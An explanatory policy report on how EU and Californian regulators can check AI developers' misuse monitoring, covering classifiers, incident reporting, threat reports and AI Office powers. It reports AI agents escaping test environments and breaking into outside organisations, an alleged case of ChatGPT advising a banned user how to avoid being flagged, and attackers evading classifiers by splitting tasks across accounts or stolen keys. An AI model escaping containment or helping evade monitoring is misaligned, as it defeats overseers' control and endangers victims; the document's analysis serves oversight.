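# How regulators can check that AI developers monitor deployed models for misuse

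## What are developers obliged to monitor, and what would count as doing it?

Misuse monitoring is a developer's continuing effort to detect, review and act on harmful use of an AI model it has released. It applies to general-purpose models, which write text and code on request, and mainly to the few companies that build the most capable ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nearly all of their customers want help with ordinary work, but a few want help breaking into a computer network or making a pathogen more dangerous. Developers test for such uses before release, but no test covers everything a determined person will try, so they also watch what customers do afterwards.

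Two laws are relevant to this monitoring. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models whose capabilities or reach could cause harm across the EU market. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these providers and has had the power to enforce their duties since 2 August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Under both laws, the developer's own staff do the monitoring. They decide what to record, tune the software that looks for misuse and read what it finds.

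### The parts of a monitoring system

A system for monitoring a hosted model (one that customers reach through an app or a programming interface) usually has five parts.

Monitoring starts with logging. Each request passes through the developer's servers, which can store the customer's prompt, the model's reply, the account and the time. If the developer doesn't store this information, nobody can examine it later. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) gives a reason to keep records before anything goes wrong: information about the lead-up to a serious incident is often spread across many places, and some of it may be gone by the time the developer learns what happened.

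No staff could read hundreds of millions of conversations, so automated classifiers screen them first. A classifier is a program, often a smaller AI model, that scores an exchange for signs of a particular kind of misuse. When the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the reply or sends the exchange to a queue for review. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more legitimate users, such as chemistry students and security engineers. Some classifiers score one exchange at a time, while others look across an account's history because a user can split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent.

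Human reviewers then read the queue. They often have only the conversation to help them decide whether a request for working attack code came from a criminal or from someone defending a network. If they confirm misuse, the developer warns the user or restricts, suspends or bans the account. A banned user may come back under another name, so a careful developer also looks for linked accounts.

The last part is escalation. Someone has to decide whether a case is serious enough to take to senior management, the police or a regulator, and a legal deadline may be running while they decide.

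All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't log its use.

### What European law requires

Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires providers of these models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks that stem from the models' use. They must also track and report serious incidents. The duty to assess and mitigate does not specify a method for monitoring customers.

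Most large developers rely on the Code of Practice for their method of compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool by which providers can show that they comply, and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Developers that don't sign must still meet the duties in Article 55 and prove compliance some other way. Signing provides no safe harbour, because under the Code's terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

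The central provision is Measure 3.5, on post-market monitoring. Post-market monitoring is the EU's term for gathering information about a model from the day it goes on the market until the provider retires it, and it covers more than misuse. Signatories promise "appropriate" post-market monitoring, mainly to learn whether the model's systemic risk might have become unacceptable and whether they need to update the report on the model that they file with the AI Office. If they build the model into their own products, the monitoring has to cover those products too.

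Eleven example methods follow. Six of them gather what other people notice:

- feedback from end users
- reporting channels, which may be anonymous
- forms for reporting incidents
- bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults
- community evaluations and public leaderboards
- regular dialogue with affected groups

A seventh is support for scientific study of the model by academics, regulators and others. The remaining four come closer to misuse:

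- watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use
- logging and analysing the model's inputs and outputs in ways that preserve privacy
- collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions, and about incidents that follow from them
- monitoring features that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer

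Signatories must "take into account" these methods but need not adopt any of them. A developer with a feedback form, a bug bounty and a leaderboard would be using three methods from the list without looking at any customer's conversations. Whether that was enough would depend on the word "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define as suitable and necessary for the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. For a hosted model that can find and exploit software flaws, a feedback form alone seems unlikely to be suitable. But the text sets no minimum, so the AI Office would have to argue this case by case.

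Measure 3.5 is about gathering information, so a developer could in principle satisfy it by studying misuse without stopping any. Stopping misuse falls under Measure 5.1, which requires signatories to put in place appropriate safety mitigations and lists "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" as one of eight examples. The five-part system described above therefore falls partly under each measure, but neither makes it compulsory. Measure 5.1 does require mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", meaning that they should hold up against people trying to get round them.

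Measure 3.5 also obliges signatories to give outside evaluators access to their models. Evaluators can use this access to test what a model can do, but they learn little from it about how the company monitors its customers.

The Code is narrower about what to watch for. Every signatory has to address four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
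- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples they draw on include child sexual abuse material and threats to democratic processes. Everyday fraud and spam may take up much of a misuse team's time, but they often won't count as systemic risks.

A signatory must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

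### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework is subject to a civil penalty. The statute lists ten topics for the framework, but misuse monitoring is not among them. The nearest are applying mitigations, identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, and internal governance to ensure that the company carries out its own processes.

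Under SB 53, a risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or by evading the control of its developer or user. On a plain reading, the cyberattack clause doesn't cover a criminal who directs a model step by step through a break-in, because a human is supervising. The customer misuse that SB 53 clearly covers is therefore help with weapons of mass destruction and attacks that a customer starts and leaves unsupervised.

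California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the legislature defined critical safety incidents mostly by harm that has already happened, so a developer generally doesn't have to report misuse that its classifier catches in time, such as someone planning a poisoning.

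A year without incident reports is therefore hard to interpret. It could mean that nobody tried to misuse the model, that the monitoring worked, or that the monitoring missed the misuse. Both reporting regimes have this problem. The EU deadline runs from when a developer becomes aware of an incident, and California's from when it discovers one, so a developer that monitors poorly will have fewer incidents to report. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that SB 53 doesn't define "discover" and advises companies' lawyers to choose their own definition.

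### A vague promise and a specific one

Much of what a regulator can enforce is therefore the developer's own wording. This is clearest in California, where developers must follow the framework they publish, but it is also true in Europe, where signatories to the Code undertake to write a framework, carry out the processes in it, and check at least once a year whether they have done so.

Take an invented developer, Northmoor, and two sentences it might publish.

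- Version A: "We monitor the use of our models for signs of catastrophic misuse and respond appropriately."
- Version B: "Classifiers screen all traffic to our most capable model for help with cyberattacks. An analyst reviews every flag within 24 hours, and we suspend the account within four hours of confirming misuse."

Northmoor could break version A only by doing almost nothing. Having one part-time analyst read a few conversations a week would arguably be enough to comply. Version B specifies a scope (all traffic, one model, one kind of misuse) and two time limits, and the company's systems would hold evidence of whether it met each of these. A checker who found that flags had waited six days for review could identify a breach without having to argue about what "appropriately" means.

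Northmoor gains little by publishing version B. California's Attorney General can hold the company to every number in it, so a cautious lawyer will prefer version A. The company can also weaken a specific promise later. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days, so a company that struggles to meet a 24-hour limit can replace it with "promptly".

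Developers also have a legitimate reason to be vague in public, because a published description of what their classifiers look for would help people evade them. SB 53 already allows for this. A developer may redact the published framework to protect cybersecurity, public safety or trade secrets, if it describes the nature of the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. The unredacted framework could therefore still be specific. Under the Code, the framework need only contain a "high-level description", but signatories must keep a detailed description of their safety mitigations and give it to the AI Office on request. In principle, then, the AI Office can get version B even where the public sees version A.

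### Existence, operation and effectiveness

Suppose that Northmoor publishes version B and someone comes to check. There are three things to ask, and they need different evidence.

It is easiest to check whether a monitoring system exists. Documents, a demonstration and a few interviews will show whether Northmoor has classifiers, a review queue, analysts and a procedure for suspending accounts. It has all of these, so it passes this test.

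Operation is about whether the system worked throughout a period. Auditors call this operating effectiveness and assess it separately from whether the control was well designed. Suppose that on nine days of a 92-day quarter, a software update made all API traffic bypass the classifier. Engineers then fixed the fault, but nobody screened the traffic that had got through. A checker who visited on one randomly chosen day would have a 90 per cent chance (83 days in 92) of finding everything in order. The daily count of flags would drop sharply for those nine days, but only a checker with records for the whole quarter would see the drop. Northmoor does fairly well on operation, though it broke its promise to screen all traffic.

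Effectiveness means that the system catches misuse. Northmoor handles 300 million conversations in the quarter. Its classifier flags 30,000 of them, analysts read every one within 24 hours, and they confirm 150 cases of real help with cyberattacks. All 150 accounts lose access within four hours. These figures would look good in an annual report even if the true number of such conversations was 1,000. In that case, the system's recall, the share of all real misuse that it catches, would be only 15 per cent (150 out of 1,000). It would have missed the other 850 because those users split their tasks over several accounts, while Northmoor's classifier scores each conversation separately.

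Northmoor's records contain the 30,000 flags and the 150 that were right. A checker can use the records to calculate the share of flags that were right (one in 200) and how fast the analysts worked. But neither the company nor a checker can work out the 1,000 from the records, however complete they are. Finding out what the system missed requires information from outside the system.

The two laws differ most on whether monitoring has to be effective. Version B contains no promise about recall, so apart from the nine days, Northmoor could miss 85 per cent of the misuse and still comply with its framework. SB 53 would cover that failure only if the company had promised a result or had made a materially false or misleading statement about how well it manages the risk. The Code requires mitigations to be robust under adversarial pressure, whatever the developer's framework says. It sets no minimum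 detection rate, so the AI Office would have to find out that Northmoor caught only 15 per cent of the misuse and then decide whether that was enough.

### Customers who misuse a model, and agents that escape a test

Much of the public argument about monitoring in 2026 has concerned incidents in which developers were running the models themselves, rather than misuse by customers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, recounts two from the summer. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports Google's disclosure in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity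 test.

Officials use the word "monitoring" for both problems. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official who said the incidents showed the importance of "the necessary monitoring activities by the developers". The AI Office's first requests for information also cover both problems. According to Constantin, they include questions about security, such as whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and separate questions about how developers monitor the use of their models.

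Post-market monitoring starts when a model goes on the market, so a test of an unreleased model falls outside Measure 3.5. The boundary isn't perfectly clear, because developers can also test models they already sell, and the Code counts a developer's own use as use. Other parts of the Code fit escaped agents better. Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory must address, and the duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life, with the five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach.

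The European Commission and some members of the European Parliament disagree about whether the AI Act itself covers the testing phase. Four members, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that the Act applies from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, in the New Indian Express, reports both positions. The dispute does not extend to customer misuse of a model on the EU market, which is clearly a risk from the model's use.

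Under California's law, a developer's framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk, by default every three months. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke into another company but hurt nobody, the developer would probably not have to report it, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

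The evidence also differs. To check how a developer handles customer misuse, a reviewer needs conversation logs, flags, reviewers' decisions and account histories, most of which are other people's private correspondence. To check how the developer contains its own agents, the reviewer needs the test environment's network records, each agent's permissions and transcripts of what it did. The developer owns all of this and could record every step without intruding on any customer. A company might keep excellent records of its tests and hardly look at its customers' traffic, or the reverse, so a good answer to the AI Office about containment is not evidence that the company reviews flagged customer activity.

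## What can outsiders learn without legal powers?

Journalists, researchers and most governments cannot order a developer to hand over its flags or account histories. They have to work from what the developer publishes, what victims find on their own systems and what employees tell the press. This is enough to show that some developers look for misuse, but outsiders can learn little from it about how much they miss.

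### Why a developer's silence is ambiguous

A developer's statement that it has found no misuse is as hard to interpret as a year without incident reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives an example. The attackers in all of its cyber cases used the Claude models Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on two others, Fable and Mythos. The company mentions safeguards that greatly reduce the help an attacker could get. These may well explain the result, but Anthropic could have reported the same thing if it had missed every attack on Fable and Mythos.

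Google's statements on autonomous cyberattacks show how quickly a company's report that it has seen none can go out of date. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), Google's threat researchers wrote on 8 September 2026 that they had not yet observed attackers running fully autonomous attack pipelines against real targets. In November they announced that they had found attackers doing something very close to this, using AI to find and exploit software flaws without human involvement. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* notes that the November findings cover the third quarter, which ended three weeks after the September statement. The activity may already have been under way at the time of that statement.

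Developers can also have a financial reason not to look for misuse, because they only have to report incidents they know about. Suppose that each incident Northmoor reports costs it $2 million in legal work, investigation and lost customers. If it misses an incident, a victim or a journalist may still trace the attack to its model, and the lawsuits and bad publicity would then cost $20 million. If the chance of being traced is 5 per cent, a missed incident costs $1 million on average, half as much as a reported one, so Northmoor would save money by looking less, even if monitoring were free. If the chance is 20 per cent, a missed incident costs $4 million on average, and Northmoor would save money by looking.

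Let *c* be what a developer loses by reporting an incident, *L* what it loses if a missed incident comes to light, and *q* the chance that it does. The developer gains from looking for incidents only if *qL* exceeds *c* by more than it spends on monitoring. A bigger fine for hiding known incidents doesn't help, because it doesn't apply to a developer that has found none. A penalty for not looking would help, as would a higher chance that somebody else discovers the incident. Victims, security firms, reporters and whistleblowers all raise that chance, and the European Commission has said that it learned of incidents from the press.

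This calculation leaves out some reasons developers have to look for misuse. Catching an attack early may prevent the harm that would lead to a lawsuit, and people who work on misuse generally want to stop it. Developers also publish cases that they would rarely have to report under either law, such as romance scams. The incentive not to look is probably strongest for misuse that outsiders seldom trace to a model, such as help with planning an attack that nobody carries out.

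### What threat reports count

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports, which describe people who tried to misuse AI models and what the companies did about them. These reports are the best public evidence that the companies monitor for misuse at all.

Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. The report consists of case studies, which Anthropic says are the most notable and novel activity it found and "aren't typical misuse". In one, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. On its page *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic says it finds such activity through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. In a separate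 analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has eight case studies, mostly of scams and covert influence campaigns. The company's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a running total of over 40 networks since February 2024, but that total doesn't show how many accounts each network had. When OpenAI reported a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign in October 2026, it did not disclose how many accounts it had banned, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

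Besides monitoring its own model, Gemini, Google learns about misuse from Mandiant, a security firm it owns that investigates break-ins for clients. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on both sources. Mandiant's investigations start with the victim, so they can uncover misuse that a developer's classifiers missed. Help Net Security reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. If investigators named the chatbot in every such case, and its developer said whether it had already noticed the attacker, outsiders could begin to count the cases that developers missed.

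The totals of 832 accounts for Anthropic and 40 networks for OpenAI cover only what the companies caught. To judge the companies' monitoring from these totals, an outsider would also need to know how much traffic each company screened, how many flags its staff reviewed and how much misuse it missed. A rise in bans could mean better detection, more attackers or more customers. If Northmoor published a similar report, it might describe the five most interesting of its 150 confirmed cases, but readers would learn nothing about the 850 cases it missed.

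Outsiders also need to know how long misuse went on before the developer noticed. Some case studies give a rough idea. One group in Anthropic's report attacked other organisations for roughly three weeks using a stolen API key, the code that gives a customer's software access to the model. A hacktivist campaign ran on stolen keys for a month. In OpenAI's Iranian case, CNA reports, the operators placed nearly 100 articles under invented bylines between July 2025 and October 2026. These dates show how long the activity lasted, but not when the developer first noticed it or how long it watched before acting. A developer may have good reason to wait, since an early ban can alert an attacker before investigators have found the rest of the group.

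### GTG-1002 and the limits of outside confirmation

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, in a report titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company says that the group, which it suspects is state-sponsored, used Anthropic's model to carry out attacks autonomously, and that every kind of attacker it investigates has since adopted the same method.

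An organisation the group attacked could find traces of a break-in on its own servers, and a security firm might recognise the group's methods. But the evidence that AI orchestrated the campaign, as the report's title claims, is mainly in the group's conversations with Claude, which Anthropic holds. An outsider would also need those records to find out how long Claude had been helping before Anthropic noticed.

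Mandiant's six-hour case supports the general claim that attackers now hand large parts of an operation to AI agents, and its evidence came from a victim rather than from Anthropic. The case makes Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 campaign more believable but doesn't confirm any of its details. Google, like Anthropic, has a stake in these claims, since it introduced a security product, AI Threat Defense, in response to its November findings.

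Outsiders can check more when a report includes indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses that other organisations can search for in their own records. Several of Anthropic's cases from September 2026 include them. In the Russian espionage case, the group had taken over systems that run hotel Wi-Fi and used them to send malware to guests, and Anthropic points to a report on the same technique that Microsoft published in July. The indicators and the Microsoft report are reasonable evidence that the attacks happened, but weaker evidence about what the AI contributed.

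Influence campaigns are easier to check because the operators have to produce something the public sees. The Russians in OpenAI's October case used ChatGPT to write memos to their superiors, claiming that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. A Peruvian news outlet had reported one such event, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). But OpenAI could not corroborate everything in the memos, and the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for. So even with the full conversations, a developer may not know how much of what it reads is true.

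### Scores built on public documents

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well 16 companies had kept eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The commitments were loosely worded, so the researchers broke them down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models for dangerous behaviour. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found a document it had published showing that it had met the indicator, and 0 if they did not. They used material available up to the end of 2024 and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

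OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, Apple last with 13, and the average was 53. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate document. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep a commitment without publishing any evidence, and that security is one reason not to disclose how it protects weights. Security is also a reason not to disclose how it monitors for misuse. Wang and colleagues defend the method as fair because companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. But a company can therefore raise its score by publishing more, without changing anything else it does.

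None of the 30 indicators covers whether a company monitors its customers for misuse. The closest is whether it "empowers" its trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful use. A better-aimed study could score companies on whether they publish a monitoring policy, name the kinds of misuse they screen for and report how many accounts they ban. Northmoor could earn full marks on all three. The scorers could not discover the nine days when its API traffic went unscreened, because its public documents would be the same whether or not this gap had occurred.

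Wang and colleagues conclude that a commitment should specify what evidence would show that a company had kept it, and that outsiders should be able to verify this evidence. They also suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they have done. The report would give outsiders more information, but the company would still choose what to include.

### How the Tumbler Ridge case came to light

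On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that the company had banned it. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reported that OpenAI had considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. In MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), a police spokesman confirmed that OpenAI contacted the force after the attack.

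In a published count of banned accounts, the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account would have looked like a success, because OpenAI's system flagged it and the company shut it down. The dispute is over whether OpenAI should have notified the police. British Columbia has since sued the company, alleging that its own human reviewers had advised it to do so. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* also reports that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only later, so the ban hadn't kept her off the service.

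The Canadian government demanded safety changes from OpenAI in February. By 26 February, the company had said that it had changed its rules and that the new ones would have led it to refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter's case to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. Press coverage and political pressure seem to have produced a quick promise, but nobody outside the company can easily check whether OpenAI applies the new rules.

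British Columbia's privacy commissioner has had trouble finding out more. In February, the office asked OpenAI for its policies, its practices and the attacker's interactions with ChatGPT, but it says the company did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. OpenAI has now asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Criminal investigators seem to have had more success. The RCMP said in September that it had used every available legal process to get information from digital platforms, and that all the companies it had approached had complied.

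The public knows less about the second account. In September, *Mother Jones* described chats in which ChatGPT allegedly advised the attacker on how to avoid being flagged again. Narcity's *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* says the *Mother Jones* article does not describe its sources. Outsiders can't confirm the article's claims without the logs, but if they are accurate, the model was helping a banned user evade monitoring, which would be a serious failure.

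It is also hard to tell from one case whether OpenAI's old threshold was unreasonable. That depends partly on how many other accounts the company had banned for violent content without telling the police, and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. If there were thousands of such users and only one hurt anyone, a lower threshold would have meant reporting many harmless people to the police. Reporters are unlikely to hear about those accounts, since they usually learn of a flagged user only after a serious act of violence.

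### What a willing developer still cannot see

Even a developer that monitors diligently cannot see some misuse. The clearest case is misuse of models whose weights can be downloaded. ynet's *גוגל*, a Hebrew news report on Google's September findings, describes a Chinese espionage group that breaks into organisations' cloud systems and installs open models there. This gives the group free computing power and lets it avoid the monitoring built into commercial services.

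Some businesses, such as law firms and hospitals, want contracts under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's replies. The developer may still be able to run a classifier while the model is answering. But an analyst who receives a flag may have no conversation to read, and nobody can search past traffic when a new kind of attack becomes known.

Developers also sell access through cloud companies, which may deal with the customer and run the model on their own servers. Depending on the contract, the cloud company may hold the logs and the customer's name while the developer sees neither. If Northmoor says it screens "all traffic", an outsider should ask whether this includes traffic through cloud companies. The cloud company might do its own screening, which would also need checking.

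Unauthorised resellers are worse because they may sell stolen API keys, and anyone who uses one appears in the developer's records as the legitimate customer. Anthropic describes a criminal trade in which thieves take keys from customers and sell them to brokers and fraudulent resellers. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report rotated between stolen keys so that his requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. A system that checks an account's history for unusual behaviour may still catch this, but banning the account would block the legitimate customer.

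Finally, each developer sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Help Net Security reports that a Chinese espionage group used a tool called CC Switch to send Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex requests for attack scripts, deceptive emails and help fixing errors. A request to fix an error in a script can look like ordinary programming, so a developer that received only those requests might have had little reason to flag the account.

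## What can the EU AI Office demand, and what has it asked so far?

The AI Office can require a developer to answer its questions, and the Commission can fine a developer that gives a misleading answer. The AI Act sets out these powers over general-purpose models in four articles: requests for information (Article 91), evaluations of a model (Article 92), corrective measures (Article 93) and fines (Article 101). The powers escalate roughly in that order. For example, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only if it didn't get enough information from its requests. But the Commission may fine a provider for breaking the Act without first evaluating its model.

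### Dialogue and requests for information

Since 2025 the AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says that they would continue and perhaps intensify after August 2026. It adds that the AI Office may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. The Act also allows for a "structured dialogue" before the AI Office requests information, access to a model or a corrective measure, but never requires one.

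A company largely decides how much to say in a dialogue, but not in response to a request under Article 91. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 91*, lets the Commission request the documents a provider had to draw up under the Act and "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies. The power to request additional information is the useful one for misuse monitoring, because much of what a checker would want to see isn't in any document the Act requires.

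Northmoor, the invented developer, had classifiers that missed all API traffic for nine days of a 92-day quarter. The Commission could ask how many API requests the company served each day and how many of them the classifier scored. The two counts would differ on those nine days. The Commission could also ask when each of the 30,000 flags arrived and when an analyst closed it, which would show whether Northmoor kept its promise to review flags within 24 hours. It could ask both questions without reading customers' conversations.

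A request for the conversations themselves would be harder to justify. The AI Office can request only information it needs to assess compliance, and nearly all of Northmoor's 300 million conversations are innocent and private. A sample of flagged conversations, with names removed, would probably be easier to defend than a copy of the logs.

Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its work.

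The Commission may be able to get some information continuously. Its procedural rules of July 2026 provide for "real or near real-time information" that a provider shares through an API, and let the Commission decide how and for how long. If Northmoor sent daily counts of requests served and requests scored, the AI Office could notice a gap between them within a day or two. The rules describe how such a feed would work but don't say when a provider must supply one. The Commission would presumably have to rely on Article 91 to require one, and show why a single set of figures wasn't enough.

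### Does a company have to answer a "simple" request?

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office titled its August 2026 requests "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because another part of the Act lets companies ignore a simple request.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July and added Article 75a. This article gives the AI Office powers over certain AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, as distinct from the models inside them. The Office can ask for information either by simple request or by decision. A company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading.

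Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction. Under it, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine. The Omnibus didn't change either article. So a provider has to answer a request under Article 91, whatever the AI Office calls it. The request must state its legal basis, so the recipient can tell which rule applies.

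According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't reply, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. The Commission may well intend to proceed this way, but Article 101 doesn't require it to ask twice. A company might have a defence if the Commission told it in the letter that replying was voluntary. The question isn't urgent yet, because the Commission says the companies it asked have replied.

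The rules also differ on partial answers. A company risks a fine for giving incorrect or misleading information in reply to a simple request about a system, and for incomplete information as well if the request is about a model. Suppose the AI Office asked Northmoor how it had monitored its API during the quarter, and the company described its classifiers accurately but left out the nine days. The answer would be incomplete even if every sentence in it were true.

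### Evaluating a model

In an evaluation, the AI Office examines the model itself instead of relying on the provider's description. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows evaluations either to assess a provider's compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

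Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, the Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while the model runs. Its access may include everything the provider's own employees can access. The provider must not slow the Commission's work with technical restrictions, and the Commission can set minimum speeds.

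The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, a developer could see which dangerous questions the evaluators asked and train its model to refuse those in particular. But misuse monitoring starts with logging, so the AI Office would have to leave it on to test whether Northmoor notices an attacker. Without logs, the classifier's flags would have no records to point to. The Commission can leave logging on because the regulation says only that it "may" have logging disabled.

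The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can pick members of the scientific panel directly, use a standing list or hold a tender. When it judges whether an expert is independent, it has to consider:

- shared ownership, management, staff or resources with any provider
- contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months
- earlier evaluations that the expert carried out for the Commission

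The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one whose independence is in serious doubt. These rules are sensible but may exclude many of the people who know the subject best. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Some of those who are qualified are paid by developers to test models.

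### Do logs, staff and review queues belong to a "model"?

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the "general-purpose AI model". Most of a misuse monitoring system is separate from the model, including stored conversations, classifiers, a queue of flags and the people who review them, so it is unclear how much of the system an evaluation can cover.

There is a fair argument that the AI Office's power to evaluate models covers all of a provider's misuse monitoring. One purpose of an evaluation is to assess whether the provider meets its obligations under the Act, which include reducing systemic risks from the model's use. An evaluation that left out monitoring, the provider's main means of reducing those risks, would be of little use. The implementing regulation also mentions the hosting infrastructure and the access that employees have, which at Northmoor would include a misuse analyst's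 access to the review queue.

The argument against this is that the regulation lists only forms of access to the model. It requires providers to give access to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned" that the evaluation needs, and an analyst's shift rota isn't an element of a model. The Commission also can't use an implementing regulation to give itself more power than Article 92 does.

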